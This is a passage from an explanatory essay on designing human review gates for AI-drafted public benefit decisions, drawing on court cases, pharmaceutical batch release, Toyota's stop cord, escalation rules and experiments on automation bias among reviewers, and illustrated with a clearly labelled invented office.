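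Patients or their heirs sued in November 2023, following an investigation by the health news organisation STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a clinician who thought someone needed one more day could not approve it without missing the goal. If it applied to an average, the clinician could keep one patient longer and still meet the goal only by sending another home sooner.

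The plaintiffs say that the company used nH Predict instead of doctors to deny coverage. Their insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The plaintiffs also argue that they overpaid for their insurance, because part of the price was for human review they did not receive. Judge John Tunheim found that federal law displaced several of their state-law claims, but he let them proceed with their claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

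UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson said the tool does not make coverage decisions and is a guide to the care a patient may need in the facility and at home, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an article in Becker's. The company says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It has also reserved the right to argue that federal Medicare law bars the whole case, that the plaintiffs skipped a required appeals process, and that they sued the wrong party, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2025) filed in the case.

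Both the reported goal and the company's reply could be true. A doctor might sign every refusal after applying Medicare's criteria, while the staff who assess patients and prepare the files aim for the predicted number of days. The doctor would have full authority to decide, but would rely on a file that someone else had shaped to fit the forecast. Anyone examining a release gate should therefore ask about the targets of the people who prepare cases as well as the reviewer's.

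The plaintiffs made a similar argument when they asked for staff records. UnitedHealth had produced documents about the medical directors involved in nursing-facility claims, and the plaintiffs wanted those about employees who deal with patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) largely ruled in their favor. It requires UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for all post-acute care coordinators who make recommendations, including medical directors. The company must also produce documents on its internal AI Review Board, on projected savings, and on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. It may withhold the tool's source code and rules, which the court did not consider relevant to the contract claims.

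The order also cites a US Senate report from October 2024, which found that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is consistent with the allegations, but a change in the insurer's policy could also have raised the rate, whatever the software predicted.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs. In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert declarations supporting a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, based on a doctrine that restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed this on 17 August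 (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026), when the motions on certifying a class were still to come.

### Medicine batches and the Toyota cord

Long before AI, two industries gave one person the power to stop an output. In the EU, a manufacturer cannot sell a batch of medicine until a *Qualified Person* certifies it. EU law requires every manufacturer to have one and sets the qualifications, normally a degree in pharmacy, medicine or a related science and at least two years' experience in medicine manufacturing.

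Under Annex 16 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, a batch stays in quarantine, behind physical barriers or computer controls, while the Qualified Person checks that the manufacturer made and tested it as its authorisation requires. The Qualified Person must then certify the batch in a register that inspectors can consult before its status changes to released.

This arrangement provides all three kinds of authority. Quarantine is the technical hold, and the law supplies the formal right. The Qualified Person also has legal duties, and national authorities can suspend someone who faces proceedings for neglecting them. That gives the Qualified Person a practical reason to refuse, and an answer to a manager who wants the batch shipped today. The Qualified Person still faces pressure, because the manufacturer usually pays their salary.

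A benefits office can copy the quarantine, the named reviewer and the register, but it should not certify drafts in batches. One certificate can cover 100,000 tablets because the manufacturer made them in the same way and tested samples against a fixed specification. Drafts from the same software on the same morning are not uniform in this way, since each depends on one claimant's circumstances. A certificate for all 400 would give the office no information about the claimant whose file contains a stranger's earnings.

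When a Qualified Person is unsure, refusing a batch is normally the safe choice for patients, unless the medicine is scarce. A benefits reviewer has no such safe choice, because holding up an award also does harm. If the office punished reviewers only for releasing errors, they would have an incentive to delay awards.

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or, in some plants, presses a button. The worker needs no permission to do this. A light and a tune call the team leader. If the two solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the leader cancels the call and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops, including when the leader does not respond.

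A Toyota worker who pulls the cord also gets help. In many offices, a reviewer who rejects a draft must then decide the case themselves while the queue grows. If rejecting a draft instead brought a colleague to look at the fault, the reviewer would have less reason to avoid doing it. The colleague could also check whether other drafts had the same fault. If others did, the office could stop releasing that type of draft until someone had corrected the cause, much as Toyota stops the line to avoid building the same defect into the next car.

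The comparison has limits. A worker can often see or feel that a part does not fit, whereas a wrong refusal may look identical to a correct one. Waiting may also harm a claimant, though it does not harm a car, and the wait can be much longer. Toyota's team leader often needs less than a minute, while an employer may take a week to confirm someone's wages. Everyone on the factory floor notices when the line stops, but a held file can go unnoticed, so managers need a daily count of held cases and how long each has waited.

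### When the reviewer is biased or inconsistent

A reviewer who can block a wrong output can also block a correct one, and may do so out of prejudice. Two reviewers may also treat identical claims differently, so that a claimant's income depends on which reviewer handles the claim, whereas software applies its rule the same way to everyone. The AP acknowledges that human assessors have biases, and that eliminating them can sometimes be a reason to use an algorithm.

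In the Polish job centres, the questionnaire offered 22 possible reasons why someone might find it hard to take up work, but homelessness was not among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some advisers chose the nearest available answer, such as health problems or a lack of skill in presenting oneself. In one office, staff made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, with almost no access to help, whatever score the software produced. The ministry encouraged suspicion in its training material, telling advisers they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers.

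However, a weaker override would not have prevented this. Advisers already avoided the official override, and they could steer the result without giving a reason by choosing which answers to enter. The ministry's log recorded the 0.58 per cent of profiles that advisers had openly changed, but not the interviews in which they had chosen the answers. An override that is easy to use and leaves a record makes bias easier to find than one that drives staff to work around it.

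The record should therefore include reasons. The ICO expects organisations to log what reviewers do to challenge or override a decision and what they considered in making the final one. A colleague should be able to check the reason. "The payslip shows that this job ended in March" can be checked, but "not convinced" is too vague. The office should not, however, demand proof that the software is wrong. The AP describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and finds them a poor leader, although an algorithm has scored their leadership at 9 from a cover letter. The assessor may start to doubt a sound judgment because it is harder to explain than a number. If the office accepts only exact reasons, the software's output will stand in most disagreements.

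A second person can also review the reviewer's changes. With the error and catch rates assumed earlier, the reviewer in the invented office changes about six of each day's 120 refusals and cuts. Between three and four of these changes correct an error, and about two introduce an error into a correct draft. A colleague could check the six files with little extra work and reverse many of the wrong changes.

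But if the colleague checked only changed drafts, the reviewer would soon learn that disagreeing with the software attracts scrutiny and agreeing does not, which would recreate the incentive in the Polish case. The office could mix in six drafts that the reviewer released unchanged, without telling the colleague which are which. The colleague would then read 12 files a day and, on the same figures, would also find an error the reviewer had missed about once every eight working days.

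The reviewer must be able to reject a draft without a colleague's prior permission. The draft should stay blocked from the moment it is rejected, and the colleague's second review should come afterwards. But if the reviewer wants to replace an award with a refusal, a second person should agree before the refusal takes effect. Otherwise, a biased reviewer could harm a claimant without anyone else checking the decision.

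Reviewers should also answer for their own work. An office can fairly discipline someone who repeatedly rejects claims from one group without a reason that colleagues accept. An above-average override rate alone is not fair grounds for discipline, because the reviewer with the highest rate may be the only one reading the files. The ICO advises organisations to have a process for re-reviewing and overturning decisions in case a reviewer is found to be "rogue". The office would need to know which cases that person handled, and to reopen their approvals as well as their rejections.

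Such a reviewer can do harm beyond their own cases if the office uses overrides to retrain its software. The ICO warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can introduce new errors into the AI system. One person's prejudice could then affect the drafts every other reviewer sees, so the office should check overrides before training on them.

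## Writing the rules for rejection, revision and escalation

Reviewers who can stop a draft also need to know when to do so. According to the EDPS, the advisers in Poland's job centres had no clear guidance on when and how to override the software, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS also cites reports that many police and judges in the Basque Country lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that assesses the risk of severe violence by a partner, and that some followed the scores uncritically. Written rules let an office decide in advance what happens to a case that a reviewer will not release, although reviewers still need to use judgment.

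### The three powers on one page

In the invented benefits office, the reviewer releases a draft only if the evidence in the file supports the result, the amount and the reasons. Otherwise the reviewer follows the table below. The deadlines are invented too, and a real office would have to set its own.

| | Revise | Reject | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | The draft contains an error, and the file holds everything needed to correct it | The draft rests on the wrong record, the wrong rule or no evidence | The reviewer cannot settle the case from the file and the rules, or the claimant may be at risk |
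| What happens to the case | The draft stays on hold until the reviewer has corrected it and reread all of it | The office closes the draft and decides the case without it | The draft stays on hold while someone else answers the reviewer's question |
| Who acts | The reviewer, and a second reviewer if the change leaves the claimant worse off than the draft did | A caseworker, using the original documents | The person named on the escalation ladder |
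| By when | The same day | Within two working days | By the deadline on the ladder |
| What to record | The old and new wording, and the document that justifies the change | The reason, the suspected fault and the name of the caseworker | The question, the answer, who gave it, and the times of both |

Reviewers may find it hard to tell when to revise and when to reject, because they can edit almost any draft until it looks right. A workable rule is to revise if the correct answer is already in the file, and to reject if the reviewer would have to establish new facts. A reviewer who establishes new facts is deciding the case again while trying to save as much of the draft as possible. A caseworker who starts from the documents is less likely to repeat the draft's mistake. If the caseworker also refuses the claim, a reviewer should read the refusal before it is sent.

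The record should take a minute or two to write. The consultancy BCG recommends a simple "report" button on the review screen. One sentence and a link to the relevant document would be enough for most cases in the invented office.

### After a revision or a rejection

A reviewer who corrects one figure has to reread the whole draft, because the same figure may appear in the calculation and the payment order. If the AI system makes the correction, the office should treat the result as a new draft, since a language model told to change one sentence may change others. A reviewer's own correction needs a second reviewer's agreement only if it leaves the claimant worse off than the original draft would have.

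A second check achieves little if the checker cannot see why the first person made the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025) describes such a case. The UK benefits department was replying to a coroner after the death of Richard Brookes. It had owed him more than £2,000 in arrears, and an employee who identified him as vulnerable arranged to pay the money in smaller amounts over eight months. A quality checker verified the calculations and a team leader verified the payments. The employee was confident of having discussed the options with Mr Brookes by phone, but had made no record of the call. The coroner was concerned that, without such notes, checkers could not properly judge whether an agreement took account of a person's vulnerabilities.

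The department accepted that the notes were inadequate and began reviewing its guidance, aiming to make notes compulsory. In its newer system for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff must answer every question on a checklist before they can continue. The invented office could likewise block the release of any revised draft that has no reason attached.

A rejected case should not go back to the same model with the same data. Suppose staff in the invented office resubmit a case uncorrected, each new draft repeats the error, and each reviewer is unaware of the earlier rejection. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, as assumed earlier, the error has a 40 per cent chance of getting through on the first resubmission and a 64 per cent chance of getting through within two. Repeated resubmission would therefore get the error past the gate even if every reviewer worked as carefully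 as before.

The office could allow a single return if someone has corrected the input and noted what they changed. The same reviewer should see the new draft beside the old one. After a second rejection, a caseworker has to decide.

The rules must also name the people who can overrule a reviewer. If every team leader could do so, one who was behind on the day's work could overturn a rejection to catch up. In the invented office, only the head of decisions has this power. To use it, the head must read the file, answer the reviewer's reason in writing and sign the release. The head should have no target for clearing the queue. If the head does not respond, the rejection stands. A reviewer who believes that the release would be unlawful can ask the legal adviser to review it beforehand, and the adviser has one working day to answer.

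### An escalation ladder

An escalation ladder sets out who receives a difficult case, how long they have to deal with it, and who gets it next if they cannot. The Department for Work and Pensions has one for large payments, generally £2,000 or more, to people who might struggle to handle the money safely. Staff look for signs such as addiction, homelessness or a risk of financial exploitation. If they find one, they pause the payment, talk to a team leader and try to reach the customer three times over 48 hours, at different times of day.

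Staff who are still worried consult a Vulnerable Customer Champion, and every processing and telephone team has one. A specialist support team takes more complex cases, and senior leaders who work with outside organisations are the next level up. Each step brings in more expertise as well as more authority. The procedure limits how long staff spend trying to reach the customer but sets no deadline for the specialists' advice.

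Hospitals have stricter deadlines. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) covers a score NHS staff use to detect deteriorating patients. If a patient newly scores 5 or 6, a competent clinician should assess them within 60 minutes. At 7 or above the limit is 30 minutes, and if the patient does not improve, a senior clinician should review them within 60 minutes. Staff record when they escalated the case, when someone responded and how senior they were. The college wants each hospital's process "to ensure that a response always occurs".

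The hospital rules also distinguish between cases where staff may escalate and cases where they must. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse decides whether to escalate a total score of 1 to 4, but must request an urgent assessment at 5 or more. The rules also treat missing information as a warning. Being unable to obtain a measurement despite having the equipment triggers an immediate response, and if staff cannot tell whether a patient's confusion is new, they assume that it is. A benefits office could likewise treat a claimant's silence as a reason to find out what has happened before it stops their money.

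The invented office could combine the two models like this:

| Trigger | First recipient | Deadline | Next recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing and the reviewer cannot obtain it | Duty team leader | Three attempts to reach the claimant within two working days | Head of decisions, one more working day |
| The rule is unclear or seems to produce an unlawful result | Benefit rules lead | Two working days | Legal adviser, two more working days |
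| The claimant may be at risk | Safeguarding lead | A reply within an hour and a plan the same day | Head of decisions, the same day |
| Two reviewers disagree | A third reviewer | One working day | Head of decisions, one more working day |

A daily rota lists the person in each post and a deputy. Reviewers must escalate any sign that a claimant is at risk, and they can escalate a case that worries them even if it fits none of the triggers.

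The third reviewer reads the file without knowing what the other two decided. The EDPS describes two forms of the *four-eyes principle*, under which a second person checks an important decision. In the sequential form, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel form, both judge the case independently, which reduces the influence of the first judgment. The parallel form suits cases where reviewers disagree, because a third reviewer who knew a senior colleague had voted to refuse might vote the same way.

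Escalation can easily become a second queue. The number of cases waiting equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one takes. If reviewers in the invented office escalate five cases a day, ten cases are waiting at any time when an answer takes two days, and 50 when it takes ten. If the recipients can answer only four a day, the backlog grows by one case every day, however strict the deadlines are.

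A case should therefore stay on the reviewer's list until the recipient accepts it, and the software should pass it to the next person when a deadline expires. Specific questions also help, because a rules lead can answer "Does a one-off bonus count as June income?" much faster than "Please advise." The answer should go to every reviewer so that no one escalates the same question the next day.

Staff may also fail to escalate at all. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Learning and improving from serious cases 2023/24* summarises lessons from 87 internal reviews. In one case, staff suspended payments without seeking advice about the customer's vulnerabilities. In another, they did not refer a customer to a senior leader when they should have. The reviews do not assign blame. They cover only cases that had already become serious, so they cannot show how often staff escalate correctly.

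People outside the organisation may notice a risk before the reviewer does. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told MPs that welfare advisers used to have direct access to the department's senior leaders but no longer do. The invented office should give advisers and social workers a phone number for its safeguarding lead.

### Three invented drafts

A hypothetical benefit pays £800 a month, less 50p for every pound earned. A draft letter would cut a claimant's June payment from her usual £620 to £410 because it counts £780 in earnings. The reviewer opens her payslips and sees that she earned the £780 in May. She earned £430 in June, so the correct payment is £585.

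The claimant's payment should fall by £35, not £210, and the file contains everything needed to work this out. The reviewer revises the month, the earnings and the payment in the draft, then rereads the whole letter and checks that the payment order matches. The correction leaves the claimant better off than the draft would have, so the reviewer can release the letter the same day without a second signature. The reviewer writes in the record, "Draft used May payslip. June payslip shows £430." If other letters that week also use the previous month's income, the reviewer reports a fault.

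A man makes a first claim and says he has no work. The draft decision is to refuse the claim on the grounds that he earns £1,900 a month at a warehouse. The payslip in his file has his name on it, but the date of birth and national insurance number belong to another claimant.

The reviewer rejects this draft because its only reason for refusing the man's claim is a stranger's income. Deleting the stranger's payslip and asking the model for a new draft would not explain how the payslip got into the file or show whether the file contains anything else of the stranger's. A caseworker decides the claim within two working days from documents the man supplied himself.

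The reviewer also reports the fault at once to the team that runs the software. That team has to find the other person, whose file may now lack their earnings, and search for more claimants with mismatched dates of birth. The data protection officer must also be told, since the letter would have disclosed one person's income to another. The office stops releasing drafts that depend on the same record-matching step until the search is complete.

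*Domestic abuse the rules don't cover.* A couple claims jointly, and the office pays the money into the man's account. The draft would stop their payments because he has not sent his bank statements. The woman has written to the office that he controls the money and that she is afraid to ask him for documents. The rules require statements from both partners and make no exception.

The reviewer has no authority to waive the requirement, so revising the draft would not help. Rejecting it would only pass the same problem to a caseworker, and the man might learn from a routine reminder about the statements that his partner had contacted the office. The reviewer escalates the case to the safeguarding lead, who must reply within an hour, and sends the legal question to the benefit rules lead at the same time. Nobody writes to the shared address or posts a message where the man could read it.

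Joint claims make such mistakes easy. The Department for Work and Pensions reviewed one case in which staff had added information about domestic abuse support to a joint claim instead of the customer's new single claim. In another, the wrong partner replied to a message on a joint claim, and staff took incorrect action and closed the claim. MPs have recommended making victims of domestic abuse a separate category in the part of Universal Credit that helps staff identify vulnerable people, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Select committee calls for statutory duty on DWP to safeguard vulnerable claimants*.

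In the invented office, the safeguarding lead contacts the woman by a route she has said is safe and asks what she wants to happen. Moving the payments to her own account might protect her or provoke him, and she can judge that better than the office can. The rules lead and the legal adviser work out whether the office can accept her evidence without his. If it can, the head of decisions signs the exception, and the rules lead drafts a permanent rule so that the next person in her position does not depend on an alert reviewer.

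### When holding a case does harm

While a case is being escalated, somebody may be waiting for money. The Department for Work and Pensions found that a long delay in awarding a disability benefit had contributed to one claimant remaining in temporary accommodation. Critics of release gates can reasonably object that careful review protects some claimants by making others wait, and that those waiting often have the least savings.

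The harm from a delay depends largely on what the claimant receives while waiting. An office therefore needs *expiry defaults*, rules on what the claimant gets if the deadline passes without a decision and the draft stays on hold.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 04-01* (2000) requires such a default for unemployment benefit, which people claim week by week. When an issue arises about someone already receiving benefit, the state should decide it by the end of the week after the week of detection. The issue counts as detected once any part of the agency has the information, even if the deciding official has not seen it. Until the deadline, the state can withhold payment for the weeks at issue, but it must pay for later weeks that the issue does not affect.

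After the deadline, the state must either find the claimant ineligible on the facts or pay immediately, on the presumption that a person it has already found eligible remains eligible. If it pays, it must warn the claimant that they may have to repay the money, and finish its inquiry as soon as it can. The department accepts that some overpayments are inevitable.

California shows both the value and the weakness of this rule. During the pandemic, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) suspended unemployment payments while it investigated eligibility. It had two weeks to decide, but by its own count about 120,000 people had waited more than 21 days, according to KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*. A lawsuit settlement then led the agency to introduce conditional payments. People who have waited more than two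 weeks can get them if they have already received at least one payment on the claim, according to California EDD's *Unemployment Determinations and Eligibility*.

People got money sooner, but the television station ABC10 later reported that hundreds of thousands of those paid were still waiting for a decision. Anyone the agency eventually found ineligible could have to repay the money, unless they qualified for a waiver. An expiry default eases the pressure on an office to decide, so it needs its own deadline. In the invented office, the head of decisions must settle every such case within ten working days. If the claimant has been honest, the office should bear the cost of its own delay where the law allows.

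That cost is usually modest. Suppose a correct cut would save the invented office £40 a week. Continuing the old payment for two weeks then costs £80, while a wrong cut causes a loss of £2,000, the figure used earlier. Continuing the payment is cheaper than releasing the cut if the cut has more than about a 3.8 per cent chance of being wrong (£80 ÷ £2,080). An average draft is above that, at 5 per cent, and an escalated one is probably far above it.

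| Draft on hold in the invented office | If the deadline on the ladder passes |
|---|---|
| Cut or end to a current payment | Keep paying the old amount and tell the claimant that it may change |
| Increase in a current payment | Keep paying the old amount and backdate the increase later |
| First award, with only the amount in doubt | Pay the lowest amount that the evidence supports |
| Refusal of a first claim | No automatic result: the head of decisions decides that day whether to make a hardship payment |
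| Payment that may reach an abuser | No automatic result: the safeguarding lead agrees a way to pay with the claimant that day |

The last two rows have no safe default. A first-time claimant has no existing payment to continue, and the American presumption does not cover initial claims because there is no earlier finding of eligibility to support it. Paying could leave someone who was never entitled with a debt, while withholding payment could leave an entitled person with nothing to live on. In the abuse case, continuing the payment keeps the man in control of the money, and stopping it could leave the woman with none. Weighing these dangers requires human judgment, so the timer should only alert someone who must decide that day.

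The Department for Work and Pensions faces the same difficulty with large arrears. A sudden lump sum can expose a vulnerable person to exploitation, but the department cannot legally withhold money it owes. The customer can choose a lump sum, staggered payments or payment to a third party. If Universal Credit staff have tried every step and still cannot reach the customer, they must issue the payment and record the steps they took.

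### When to suspend the whole system

If the software starts to fail in many cases at once, reviewing one draft at a time is not enough. The reviewer in the invented office normally changes about six of the 120 refusals and cuts each day. A manager might propose suspending the system whenever that number doubles to 12. But some days will reach 12 by chance. If each draft independently has a 5 per cent chance of being changed, the number of changes (X) follows a binomial distribution, and

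P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − the sum, for k from 0 to 11, of C(120, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(120 − k) ≈ 0.017

Here C(120, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts out of 120. The result is 1.7 per cent, or about one working day in 58, so the office would suspend a healthy system about four times a year.

The proposed rule is also slow to detect a real problem. If the software's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, 12 of the 120 drafts would be wrong. The reviewer would catch about seven of those and wrongly change about two correct ones, making about nine changes in total. The count would reach 12 on only 23 per cent of days. A weekly total does better on both measures because random highs and lows partly cancel out over 600 drafts.

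| Alarm in the invented office | False alarms | Chance of an alarm within a five-day week if the error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more changes in a day | About four a year | 72% |
| 15 or more changes in a day | About one in four years | 21% |
| 42 or more changes in a week | About one a year | 79% |

The daily limit of 15 is useful for sudden, severe failures. If 20 per cent of drafts were wrong, it would be reached on about two days in three.

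The office could therefore use this rule:

- After a single fault that could affect other claimants, such as a stranger's record in a file, stop releasing that type of draft at once.
- After 12 to 14 changes in a day, have a colleague read the changed drafts that afternoon and look for a shared cause.
- After 15 changes in a day or 42 in a week, suspend the AI system for all refusals and cuts.

Any reviewer can apply the first part of the rule until the end of the day, when the head of decisions confirms or lifts the stop. The head is also responsible for a full suspension.

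Real cases are not fully independent, so alarms will probably be more frequent than the table shows. For example, one employer's faulty wage report could affect ten claimants on the same morning. The alarm would lead the office to something it needed to correct, even though the software might not have failed. A stricter new reviewer could also set off the alarm, so someone should read the changed drafts before blaming the software or the reviewer. If a twelfth change got reviewers into trouble, they might let the twelfth bad draft through. A sudden fall in changes also needs attention, as a later section explains.

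False alarms take up staff time. If staff need 30 minutes to decide each refusal or cut by hand, 120 decisions take 60 hours, or a full day's work for eight people. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a "stand in" time, which is how long the fallback will run while developers fix the problem. It also expects organisations to document the error rates they will tolerate, which makes it harder for a manager to raise the limit on the day it is exceeded.

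During a suspension in the invented office, existing payments continue and caseworkers start with people who have no income. The head of decisions can restart the system only after reviewers have checked its new drafts against the original documents and found them correct, both for the cases that failed and for a fresh sample. The supplier's assurance that the fault is fixed is not enough. The office must also reopen decisions it released while the fault was present, because a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors lets two wrong decisions out for every three they stop.

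## Helping the reviewer see the error

A reviewer with the authority to stop a draft, and rules for when to do so, still has to notice that the draft is wrong. The calculations for the invented benefits office assume that the reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong drafts. In most of the experiments described here, people who saw a wrong recommendation did worse than that. Where researchers also tested people without any recommendation, the people without one usually did better on the same cases.

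### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The clearest estimate of automation bias among doctors comes from a 2023 experiment, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In that experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

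| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the 12 images wrong. If the reviewer in the invented office did as well as the inexperienced radiologists, the gate would stop about one of the day's six wrong refusals and cuts. If the reviewer did as well as the most experienced group, it would stop nearly three, still fewer than the three or four assumed so far.

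These percentages don't transfer directly to other workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in daily use. Also, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, compared with 5 per cent of the invented office's drafts. Rarer errors could be even harder to catch, because a reviewer has less reason to expect one. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have done alone.

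*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked at those images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods when they used the tool.

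False alarms had a different effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, compared with 21 per cent when they worked alone. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did with the tool, even though it had flagged three areas.

A false alarm gives the reader something specific to examine and dismiss, which an omission does not. This suggests that a benefits reviewer will notice more easily when a draft cites a stranger's payslip than when it ignores the claimant's letter about a disability. But the study had only ten readers, and all of them worked without AI first, so some of the change may come from the second reading.

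Less experienced readers may not dismiss false alarms so easily. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers, tested how people respond when an AI marks a harmless feature of a brain scan as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23 per cent when the false finding was on screen. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but together with the mammogram results they are a reason not to staff a gate with an office's newest employees.

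### Overriding often, but for the wrong reasons

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in the summer of 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

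About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told users which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also listed how each characteristic affected the grade, so a user could see two plus signs for a man and two minus signs for a woman.

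The professionals followed the fair AI as much as the generic one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while users of the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with either AI as without one.

The participants often overrode the software. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The discrimination still got through despite these frequent overrides, which a manager might have taken as a sign that the human check was working well.

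One reason may be that nobody can see discrimination in a single pair of candidates. The man may really be the better one in any given case, and the unfairness appears only across hundreds of decisions. A reviewer at a release gate has the same limited view. The Commission's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), therefore recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people make with AI, as well as testing the AI itself.

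The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out to be right. The views of 13 volunteers can't be assumed to represent the whole sample, but both requests are reasonable, and an office can meet them at little expense.

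### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions about child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using data such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history. For the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

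The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown staff scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done up to December 2017.

Staff often acted as though they had seen the correct score. Among cases that the tool had scored between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of them led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 per cent in the other cases with similar scores. When the correct label was "mandatory screen-in", the score staff had seen made little difference to how likely they were to investigate.

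Staff did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. So they rejected the label more often when it was wrong, even though this meant going to a supervisor. But they still accepted most of the wrong labels.

The mammogram readers did the opposite, missing what the software missed and dismissing its false alarms. The groups may have differed because a radiologist had the same image as the AI, while the hotline staff had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. They also note that staff had time to check the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They wonder whether people who start work after a tool arrives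 will do as well.

The study looked back at past decisions, so it cannot establish which of these conditions mattered most. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. The study also doesn't show that staff knew the tool was faulty, as they may have given weight to what the caller said. Whether staff knew makes no difference to the child in a particular case, but an office also needs to find the fault, and a reviewer who works around it may never report it.

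### Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing

Adding an explanation to each output may not help the reviewer catch errors, even though a reviewer who can see why the software recommends a refusal might be expected to spot a bad reason. The EDPS includes the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight in its list of questionable assumptions, and an experiment on prescribing shows why.

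Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had already rated each drug for each patient as a best, fair or worst choice, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Each clinician decided five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong.

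The clinicians' average score was 0.357 when they decided alone. It was 0.384 with correct recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.299 with wrong ones. The lowest score, 0.262, came when the wrong recommendation had an explanation listing four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. This was significantly lower than the score when clinicians decided alone.

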